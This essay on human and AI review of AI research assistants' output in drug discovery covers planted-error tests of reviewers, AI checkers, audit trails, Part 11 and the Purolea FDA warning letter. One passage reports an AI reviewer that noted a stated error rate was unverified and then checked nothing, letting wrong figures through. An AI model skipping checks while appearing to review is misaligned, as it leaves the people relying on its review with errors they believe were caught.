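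Results can also improve while oversight weakens. Suppose an older assistant gets 10% of the 200 rows wrong and the reviewer, who is used to finding mistakes, catches 80% of them, leaving four errors. A newer assistant gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 30%, leaving about three. The table is slightly better, but the reviewer now removes about one error instead of 16. The company would be right that its tables have improved, but Mitchell and colleagues would also be right that the person has mostly dropped out of the loop. A regulator who relies on the reviewer's signature as a separate safeguard would get very little protection from it.

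## How can review be arranged so that it catches errors?

A signature on the target table shows that somebody approved it, but not how many of its errors they caught. A company can measure that by treating review like a medical test, which detects some share of the people who have a disease. If 5% of the table's 200 claims are wrong, it contains 10 errors, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them misses four.

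The 60% is invented and may be slightly too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, 639 students caught 54% of 12 planted errors, which included made-up citations and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Neither task is much like checking a toxicology claim, so a company would have to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

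Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, which probably helps reviewers notice it, whereas a wrong value in a tidy table usually looks as plausible as the right one.

### Why two reviewers miss the same errors

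A second reviewer of equal skill would catch 60% of the remaining four errors and leave 1.6 on average, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. They rarely are, because some errors are hard for everyone. For example, six of the 10 errors might be easy to catch and four hard:

| | 6 easy errors | 4 hard errors | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share each reviewer catches | 90% | 15% | 60% |
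| Errors left after one reviewer | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Errors left after two reviewers | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they miss three errors instead of 1.6. A third reviewer of the same kind would only reduce that to about 2.5.

Two people who start from the same AI answer are even less independent. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Two inexperienced readers who both see a wrong suggestion have about a 64% chance of both getting the answer wrong (0.802²), compared with about 4% when both see a right one.

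The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with a real product. It does suggest that the second reviewer of the target table should work from the papers, without the assistant's summary or the first reviewer's notes. A reviewer with different training might also find different errors. At five minutes per row, a second full review would take another 17 hours.

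### Planting errors to measure detection

To plant errors in a table, also called seeding, someone changes 20 rows that experts have already confirmed and keeps a list of the changes. The reviewer then checks the table as usual. Afterwards, the person with the list counts how many planted errors the reviewer caught, then removes every planted error before anyone uses the table.

If the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. Planting around 100 errors would narrow the interval to about 10 points either way, and a company could spread them over several tables.

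The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewer found six real errors, the table probably had about 10 (6 / 0.6), so about four are left. The ends of the interval give a range of one to 11 left, and that doesn't account for luck in which real errors the reviewer noticed. The company would at least know that it can't describe the table as free of errors.

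The person scoring the test has to be careful with objections to rows that nobody changed. Some are false alarms, but *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that others may identify real errors. An automatic score would wrongly count these valid objections against the reviewer.

Planted errors also need checking, because a change that an expert would consider acceptable isn't an error. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good way to do this. Reviewers saw two versions of an experiment, one containing a planted flaw, and chose the sounder design. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential.

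Drug manufacturers should find the general approach familiar. The consultant Ulrich Köllisch notes in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* that they already use statistics to validate variable processes such as visual inspection.

### When planted errors give the wrong answer

The estimate is only useful if people catch planted errors about as often as real ones. The most common problem is probably that planted errors are too easy to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers and had to discard the first batch because the models found them too easily. In the *EduPanel* experiment, the experts caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest.

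Planted errors can also differ from the errors an assistant tends to make. A wrong number is the easiest error to plant, but an assistant may seldom get numbers wrong. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that people checked 618 numbers in five AI-written papers and found one mistake. More of the remaining problems were overstated claims, such as a conclusion about linear classifiers in general from a study that had tested only one.

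The mix of errors can change the estimate a lot. Say the 20 planted errors were 10 wrong numbers, of which the reviewer caught nine, and 10 exaggerated claims, of which they caught three, for an overall catch rate of 60%. If eight of the 10 real errors are exaggerated claims and two are wrong numbers, the reviewer will catch about 4.2 of them (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3), not the six expected from a 60% rate. A company should therefore keep a list of the real errors it finds and plant similar ones.

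*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, found that most unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different source than the paper claimed. A realistic planted error for row 12 would therefore be the fold change from an earlier run that included a faulty sample, which would be harder to catch than a random number.

Other giveaways are easy to overlook. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs and had an AI system review the briefs. When the wrong figure was another company's, the same number appeared twice in the brief. The reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

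Omissions are the hardest errors to plant well in a test of reviewers, and probably the hardest to catch. Test designers might delete the sentence "blocking the gene killed two of ten mice" from a summary and see whether the reviewer notices. Without a few omissions, the test only measures how well reviewers check what the summary says.

The number of planted errors also matters. Software tests often use many, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) corrupts 25 of every 50 claims. A person who finds a mistake in every second row will stay alert. People tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. Adding 20 errors to a table that already has 10 triples the error rate, so planting two or three in each of several tables is more realistic. Reviewers may also try harder if they know which table is the test.

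Most of these problems make the measured rate too high. If a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors, it's safer to assume they catch less than 60% of real ones.

### Judging first and giving reasons

The company can hide the assistant's answer until a toxicologist has read the papers and recorded their own value, so that the answer doesn't anchor their judgment. This takes longer than ordinary checking, so it makes most sense for perhaps the 20 most important rows.

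Hiding the answer is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a person's routine so that they have to think before accepting an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. It also cites a study in which three forcing methods didn't reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The methods failed especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. So the method probably helps, but how much seems to depend on the task and the person.

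Asking for a reason is less work. The reviewer sees the assistant's answer but must explain why they accept it instead of just ticking a box. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The methods that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

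The wording of the question can affect whether a reviewer opens the paper. A reviewer can answer "Why do you accept this row?" with "supported by the literature" 200 times without opening one. "Which species did the paper measure, and in how many animals?" is harder to answer without looking. A reviewer could still ask an assistant to write the answers, so somebody should compare a few of them with the papers. Requiring an extra click, one of the measures that Ibrahim and colleagues list, takes almost no time, but the click would probably become a habit within a week.

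Noticing a problem isn't always enough either. The experts in the *EduPanel* experiment agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A review form should therefore require a reviewer who has doubts to take a specific action, such as marking the row "unresolved" so that no one can use it until a colleague has looked at it.

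### Choosing which rows to check

*Human in the Middle* (Hullings and White) describes how the drug company Formation Bio reviews AI output for clinical trials. The software splits its output into parts, and experts review the high-risk parts first. For example, they approve the definition of what a trial measures before they look at variables calculated from it. They also check intermediate steps, which should stop an early mistake from spreading. The paper doesn't report how many errors this catches.

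Lijo suggests deciding whether a check is worthwhile by comparing the time it takes with the time an undetected error would take to deal with later. In the target table, checking a row takes five minutes, the row has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. Each check therefore has a 3% chance of catching an error, so it saves time on average if an error would take more than 167 minutes to deal with later (5 / 0.03).

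An error in the row about the gene's discovery date would waste a few minutes, so nobody needs to check that row. An error in row 143 could leave a volunteer without heart monitoring, and any sensible estimate would treat that harm as equivalent to at least three hours of lost time. One full review lowers the error rate to 2%, after which a second check of the same row is worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than losing about seven hours. Row 143 still warrants a second check, and so, probably, does every other row about safety.

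Before review starts, the company should decide what reviewers must check. Otherwise, reviewers will decide for themselves when they are tired. In the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported checking about 70% of the text that AI drafted for them. The survey can't show whether they skipped the safest 30% or just stopped checking carefully, but clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less.

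Another approach is to have a person check only the rows to which the assistant gives low confidence scores. If 40 rows have low scores and contain six of the 10 errors, checking them takes 3.3 hours and catches about 3.6 errors, roughly three times as many per hour as a full review. But 6.4 errors remain, and four of them are in rows that nobody checked.

A team that uses this approach should therefore also check every high-consequence row, whatever its score, and a random sample of the rest.

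### A second model as checker

An AI checker costs very little. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors at about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so different models find different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

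The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error getting past all of them would have been under 2%. Seven did, so the systems clearly tend to miss the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar result in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

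Performance also varies a lot by product and by type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 40.7% of errors planted in astrophysics papers but 8.9% of those planted in citations. Two freely available reviewer models caught less than 3% overall. A company should test a checker on tables like its own before relying on it.

The main drawback is the time people spend reading the checker's comments. GPT-5.5's 71 catches were among 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms, and some may describe real flaws in the original papers. At a minute per comment, a scientist would need about 50 minutes for each paper.

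When an agent and a human disagree, the scientist should check the source rather than automatically accept either answer, since either may be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86%. A further check of the disagreements found errors on both sides.

The material a checker receives matters as much as the choice of model. *ScientistCrew* warns that an auditor that compares sentences with a list of claims inherits any mistakes in the list. A checker for row 143 should therefore get the papers themselves rather than the assistant's notes on them.

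The reviewer also shouldn't get reassuring information about the assistant. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer could look up nine figures in company filings before approving each brief. When its instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, it let no wrong figures through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the approved briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

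The experiment used one model, with the costs of checking and of errors written into its instructions, so these effects won't be the same size everywhere. In any case, the company can easily fix the problem by leaving the error rate out and using ordinary software to make the checker go through every row.

Simple automatic checks can fail badly too. *Beyond fabrication* found that searching an agent's files for a reported number accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers, because the number is there but belongs to something else. A stricter method, which traced each number to the run that produced it, certified only about a quarter of claims, but 78 of the 85 it certified were traceable. For the target table, that could let reviewers spend less time on perhaps 50 rows. Reviewers would be wrong to treat the other 150 as false, since most uncertified claims in that study were fine.

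### Leaving calculations to tested software

If tested software does the calculation and the language model only writes the query, reviewers don't have to look for some kinds of error. The scientist then checks one query instead of every number that comes out of it.

Rob Brown told Buntz that Sapio Sciences' agent always returns its results together with the search it ran. A biologist who sees the search terms can notice a missing gene name in seconds, which nobody could do from the results alone.

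Potato, which automates laboratory work, applies the same division to laboratory experiments. Its language model interprets papers and proposes ideas, while conventional software calculates volumes and plans how a robot transfers liquids. Ryan Kosai, the company's chief technology officer, told Buntz that being "95% correct about volumes" can invalidate a whole experiment.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and neither includes a measured error rate. Their reasoning is still sound for questions that software can answer by calculation. A tested script could produce every fold change in the target table, and the reviewer would then check the script, the list of samples and the choice of statistical model. Writing and testing the script is worthwhile for an analysis the company repeats but less so for one it runs once.

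### Checking the process as well as the items

The deviation-rating tool in Bhandari's case, described earlier, shows the limits of checking one output at a time. Pharmaceutical Online reports that the model had never been given data from the packaging site, but the quality team approved each rating until the company compared several months of ratings by site.

The reviewers could have missed the error without being careless. Each had one report with one rating, and "medium" is a believable rating for most packaging problems. The error was visible only in the pattern across reports.

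If 15% of deviations deserve a high rating, ten reports in a row without one would happen by chance about 20% of the time (0.85^10), so a run of ten doesn't show that anything is wrong. Thirty in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. At five reports a month, the company would need about six months to collect thirty, and a serious problem could go untreated in the meantime. Packaging might also be less risky, so the pattern is a reason to reread the reports but doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong.

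An earlier check, which requires no waiting, is to ask whether the model's training data included this site. After the incident, Bhandari's client began requiring a formal change and an assessment to use the tool at any site not in its training data. A drug-discovery team could require the same when it uses an assistant for a new disease or species, or when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

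The target team can also sort its table by tissue, species and source, which takes a few minutes and makes gaps visible. For example, if six of 40 rows about the liver mention harm but none of 40 rows about the heart do, the gene may be harmless in the heart, or the assistant may have missed a group of heart papers, perhaps because cardiologists use another name for the gene.

Process checks don't replace item checks, though. If the assistant misreads one paper and gets only row 143 wrong, no trend will reveal it.

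### What a falling change rate means

Draft European rules would require manufacturers to monitor reviewers in some cases. In ISPE's magazine, Stockton and colleagues recommend tracking how often reviewers change or add to the AI's output. This rate is easy to collect, but a fall can mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped catching its mistakes.

Here is how both could look for tables of 200 rows, ignoring false alarms:

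| | January | June, if the assistant improved | June, if the reviewers stopped checking carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows | 20 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Share the reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Rows changed | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Errors left | 4 | 1.5 | 14 |

In June, the reviewers change six rows in either case. A manager who sees only that number might reward the team for a better assistant even if the finished tables contain more than three times as many errors as before.

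Planting errors can show which explanation is right. With 20 planted errors, reviewers who catch 80% would find about 16, and reviewers who catch 30% would find about six. The 95% intervals for those results (56% to 94% and 12% to 54%) don't overlap, so even a test this small would usually distinguish the two explanations, which call for opposite responses. Stockton and colleagues mention that monitoring may lead to more training for reviewers or more autonomy for the AI, and it would be a mistake to give an assistant more autonomy when its reviewers have stopped checking.

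The logged time per row is another useful clue to how carefully someone reviewed a table. A reviewer who approved 200 rows in 40 minutes spent an average of 12 seconds on each and can't have read the papers. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the reviewer may have left the table open while doing something else.

Reviewers' changes can also be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of hospital quality data in which nearly half the discrepancies between AI and human answers were human errors. Someone should therefore check a sample of the changes to decide who was right. Otherwise, a reviewer who wrongly changes many good rows looks more diligent than one who leaves them alone.

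### Does full review cancel the time saved?

An assistant saves less time if a scientist has to check everything it produces. Lijo reanalyses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI draft. GPT-5 wrote its drafts in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, a person who reviewed each one would work at most 3.6 times as fast as before (404 / 113.5), although OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster. A second full review would lower that limit to about 1.8 times.

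Drafts aren't perfect, so the real gain is smaller. Lijo's lower figure is only 1.12 times, assuming experts redo every draft that isn't at least as good as their own work.

Many published time savings don't include the time people need to review the AI's work. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 3.5 hours for the model and 25 to 30 hours for human raters, but the 3.5 hours covers extraction alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports a drop from 116 hours to 10, but this also covers only the AI's part of the work, and the paper still advises people to verify the results.

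AI can save time even when a person checks its work. Gartlehner and colleagues measured a median saving of 41 minutes per study, with the human check included. But checking isn't always quicker than doing the work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care clinics. AI drafts often missed the clinical context, and in some cases editing them could add work.

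The usual reply to the objection is that reviewers should put more effort into the rows where errors would do more harm. Suppose 30 of the 200 rows could affect a safety decision. Reviewing those twice, independently, takes five hours, and checking a random 30 of the rest once takes another 2.5. The total is 7.5 hours instead of 17, with more protection where an error could hurt someone. Most of the errors in the other 170 rows will remain, so the team has to mark the rows it hasn't checked and check any that somebody later wants to use for a safety decision.

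A team needs much stronger evidence to skip review entirely. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a certain kind of row are wrong, it has to check about 300 such rows and find no errors. An assistant that gets 5% of its claims wrong has almost no chance of passing that test.

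## What must be recorded, and who answers for the result?

A team that leaves some rows of the target table unchecked may need to check them two years later, after the scientists who ran the assistant have left and the vendor has replaced the model. Whether it can depends on what it saved.

Drug regulators summarise what they expect of records with the acronym ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The principles are older than AI research assistants, but they apply to an agent's run quite naturally:

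| Principle | What it means | In an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | People can tell who or what made each entry | The log separates the agent's actions from the scientist's |
| Legible | People can read and understand the record | Nobody needs the vendor's software to open the log |
| Contemporaneous | The entry dates from the time of the work | The system saves each step as it happens |
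| Original | The company keeps the first record or a verified copy | The agent's first table survives next to the corrected one |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | The log gives 22 samples if the agent used 22 of the 24 |
| Complete | Failures and repeats are included | The log includes rejected papers and abandoned analyses |
| Consistent | Dates and sequence agree | The agent, its tools and the lab notebook use the same clock |
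| Enduring | The record lasts as long as the rules require | The log outlives the contract with the vendor |
| Available | People can find the record when they need it | An inspector can see the history of row 143 on request |

When an agent works through a scientist's login, the log records the agent's actions as the scientist's, for example 400 database queries in an hour. Giving the agent a separate account, linked to the person who started the run, avoids this.

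A scientist who forgot to save the log might ask the assistant what it did. The reply would be new text written after the event, like a lab notebook entry written on Friday for Monday's work. It might not match what happened, for the same reasons that a model's explanation of its answer can be unfaithful.

### Part 11 and Annex 11

The US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, sets the conditions under which FDA will trust a computer file as much as signed paper. A company must validate the system, limit who can use it and keep an audit trail, a protected, time-stamped record of who or what created or changed each piece of data. If a toxicologist corrects row 143 from "barely active" to "active", the audit trail must keep both values.

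Rules other than Part 11 determine which records a company must keep. Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) explains that Part 11 applies when the company keeps those records electronically instead of on paper, or relies on electronic versions for regulated work. For example, good laboratory practice requires a laboratory to keep the raw data from an animal safety study, so Part 11 covers an agent's files if they are part of those data.

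None of the good-practice rules requires the discovery team to keep its target table. Under FDA's 2003 guidance, Part 11 also doesn't cover records that a company uses only to prepare a submission, unless another rule requires the company to keep them. So the agent's log, which could show where row 143 came from, probably doesn't have to meet Part 11, even though an electronic submission containing that row does.

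Annex 11 is the European counterpart to Part 11 for drug manufacturing. The 2011 version covers many of the same topics and also expects companies to document why they changed or deleted data, which Part 11 doesn't explicitly require. For row 143, the reason ("the second paper measured mice") would be more useful to a later scientist than the time of the change.

European regulators are revising Annex 11 and published a draft in July 2025, together with Annex 22, the proposed annex on AI. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the revision tightens controls on audit trails and electronic signatures and strengthens the duty to oversee suppliers. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments by April and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. Annex 22 received less than half as many comments.

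EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the European Commission the final text of the new Annex 11, in parallel with Annex 22. EMA now expects Annex 22 in early 2027, so Annex 11 may well be late too. The 2011 version applies until the new one takes effect.

### What another scientist needs to reconstruct row 143

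Suppose the agent based row 143 on three papers and on a short calculation with a public database of gene activity in human tissues. To work out how it reached "barely active in the heart", another scientist would need:

- the question, word for word, with any earlier conversation and any standing instructions that the company added
- the exact version of the model, the agent software and its tools
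- the settings, such as the limit on tool calls
- the search terms, the date of the search, the 9,060 papers it returned and the reason for each rejection
- the passages that the model received from the three papers, with the date or version of each paper, because journals correct and retract papers
- the release of the database and the list of samples used
- the code, with the versions of the software packages it needs
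- the intermediate results, including any analyses that the agent tried and dropped
- the reviewer's changes, with a name, a time and a reason for each

A record that shortens the question to "heart activity of the gene" would omit a leading remark such as "we expect this gene to be quiet in the heart".

Most of this takes up little space. At about two kilobytes each, 9,060 abstracts come to 18 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video. Raw molecular data can be thousands of times larger, but the log can store a hash instead of its own copy. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single reading, the hash no longer matches, so the scientist knows the file isn't the one the agent used.

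A company may be unable to save some items because vendors don't always reveal their own standing instructions or the model's full reasoning. The log should at least record that these are missing.

In Pharmaceutical Technology, a quality lead at the drug company Takeda and the head of the software company GxPilot recommend a lighter record for manufacturing documents. They want firms to keep the approved source documents, the main checks, the changes and the approval history, but not necessarily every informal prompt. They also advise against using AI to establish the factual basis of such a document. Staff should collect the approved sources first, the AI should draft from them, and a reviewer should compare the draft with the sources.

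That works well for a cleaning procedure, where the prompt hardly matters once the reviewer has the right sources. But an AI research assistant's job is to find the factual basis. The wording of the prompt affects which papers it finds, so the discovery team has good reason to keep its prompts.

### Why the same question gives different answers

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If option *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

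pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the options. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. Suppose the next word in row 143 could be "low", with a score of 2, or "moderate", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "low" 73% of the time. At 0.5, it picks "low" 88% of the time. At zero, the software takes the option with the highest score.

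Even at zero, the answer can change, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A vendor's servers process many customers' requests together, and the amount of other traffic can change the order in which the servers add numbers. If "low" and "moderate" have almost equal scores, that tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.

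An agent's results vary more between runs than a single answer from a model does. New papers appear between runs, and one different search term at the start can lead to different papers, code and tables. Setting the temperature to zero, where the vendor allows it, doesn't prevent the variation caused by new papers.

"Reproducing" a result can therefore mean several things:

| What the scientist does | What they need | What they can learn |
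|---|---|---|
| Repeats the run by asking the agent again | The same model, tools and sources | How much the answer varies |
| Reruns the saved code on the saved data | The code, data and software versions | Whether the numbers follow from the data |
| Reconstructs the run from its records | A complete log | Which papers, data and choices led to the claim |

If someone repeats the run in 2028 and the agent lists the gene as highly active in the heart, the original row may have been wrong, newer papers may have changed the evidence, or the answer may vary from run to run. Getting "barely active" again wouldn't confirm the original row, because the agent could have based its answer on different papers.

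Rerunning the code checks only the database calculation in row 143. The agent's reading of the three papers isn't in the code, so the scientist has to compare the saved passages with the claim. An inspector who asks how the company reached its conclusion in 2026 needs a reconstruction of the run. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the company can still reconstruct the run and rerun the code, but it can't repeat the run.

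### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

A vendor may change a hosted model without notice or switch it off. Some vendors offer dated versions that stay fixed until the vendor retires them, so the customer at least knows when to retest. A downloaded model avoids both problems, provided the company also keeps the software and hardware to run it.

Drug companies already handle this sort of problem through change control. Before the new version is used for regulated work, someone identifies which tasks it could affect, the team retests it on those tasks, and an authorised person approves or rejects the change. The company records each step.

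The total score on a retest can hide new mistakes. Say the company has 200 questions with known answers, and the old model gets 190 right while the new one gets 192. The new model may have corrected all ten old mistakes and made eight new ones. If six of those eight involve treating a result from mice as a result from people, the company shouldn't use the new model for safety questions until it has fixed the problem.

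Some of those 18 changes may be due to chance, so the team should first run the old model twice. If about 18 answers also differ between those two runs, the update may have made no real difference. The team can make this comparison only while the old model is still available, so the customer needs enough notice. AstraZeneca's developers needed at least a week for each change of model, and a company with more uses to retest would probably need longer.

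Updating the model doesn't make the old rows wrong. Row 143 still depends on its three papers and the database. But a retest may uncover a fault in the old model, for instance that it often confused two genes with similar names. The company then has to find every claim that version produced. If the tables don't record the model version, the company has to recheck all of them.

If the old model has already gone, a scientist can still recheck those claims from the saved papers and data.

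### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, FDA sent Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, a warning letter about its reliance on AI output. The letter cited 21 CFR 211.22(c). NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes it as the first to cite a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. There seems to be no similar later case, and no comparable letter about a research table.

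FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) cited the company for not properly reviewing the documents that its AI agents had written. Investigators had inspected the company's factory in October 2025.

The company had also distributed drugs without process validation, the documented evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

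Purolea had stopped production by the time FDA wrote. If it resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. FDA also told the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation before seeking to resolve its compliance status. It gave the company 15 working days to respond.

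The consultant may matter more than the clearance. A reviewer could read every document the agents wrote without noticing that a requirement was missing. To find the gap, the reviewer would have to know what the law requires or compare the documents with a list of the requirements. Clearance by someone who didn't know about process validation would not have caught it.

In *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr regards the letter as the moment FDA moved from guidance to enforcement on AI in manufacturing. That seems a lot to infer from this case. The investigator also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so FDA would probably have sent a warning letter anyway. The letter does show that FDA won't accept an AI agent's failure to mention something as an excuse.

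### What does a signature add?

Companies that sell AI assistants often point to the scientist's signature as the safeguard. Rob Brown of Sapio Sciences, for example, holds the scientist who signs the record responsible for its content. This suits vendors, since it makes the customer answer for the product's mistakes, but it's also close to what regulators expect. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) advises companies that they remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including errors and omissions.

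The objection is that a signature can assign blame without adding any oversight. A toxicologist might get one working day to approve the 200 rows, although checking them against their sources takes 17 hours. The toxicologist can't see the 9,000 rejected papers and lacks the statistical training to judge whether the agent should have adjusted row 12 for laboratory batches. They sign because the project needs a signature. If row 143 later proves wrong, the company knows whom to blame, but the signature did nothing to prevent the error. The signature may even have done harm if a manager cancelled another check because "a scientist reviews everything".

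Defenders of the signature reply that someone needs both the power to stop a bad result and a reason to use that power. A company can't question an agent about its judgement two years later or hold it to a professional duty. A named person who expects to answer for the table has a reason to open the papers, and to refuse to sign when there isn't time to read them. If no one is named, each person can assume that someone else has checked.

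The reply is convincing only if the person can refuse. American manufacturing rules partly provide for this, because 21 CFR 211.22 gives the quality unit authority to reject materials, products and procedures as well as responsibility for approving them. They also require enough qualified staff for the work. A company that gives its reviewer a day for 17 hours of checking can't reasonably argue that the reviewer's signature meets the purpose of those rules. The signature doesn't free the company from responsibility either; FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner.

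So there is a good case for requiring a signature, but a signature alone is poor evidence that anyone checked. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted in NutraIngredients, suggests a better standard: staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of a document instead of pushing the responsibility onto AI. A manager could ask the toxicologist to explain row 143 using the three papers, without the assistant's summary. The manager could also count how often reviewers refuse to sign. If nobody has refused in 50 tables, the tables may all have been good, or reviewers may believe they can't refuse.

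Part 11 already requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The target team could make that meaning more specific. The toxicologist could sign for comparing the 30 safety rows with their source papers, and a statistician for the choice of model behind the molecular rows. The project leader, who set the deadline, could sign for the decision to leave 140 other rows unchecked. If one of those rows later turns out to be wrong, the record will show that the toxicologist didn't miss the error, because the project leader had decided to leave that row unchecked.
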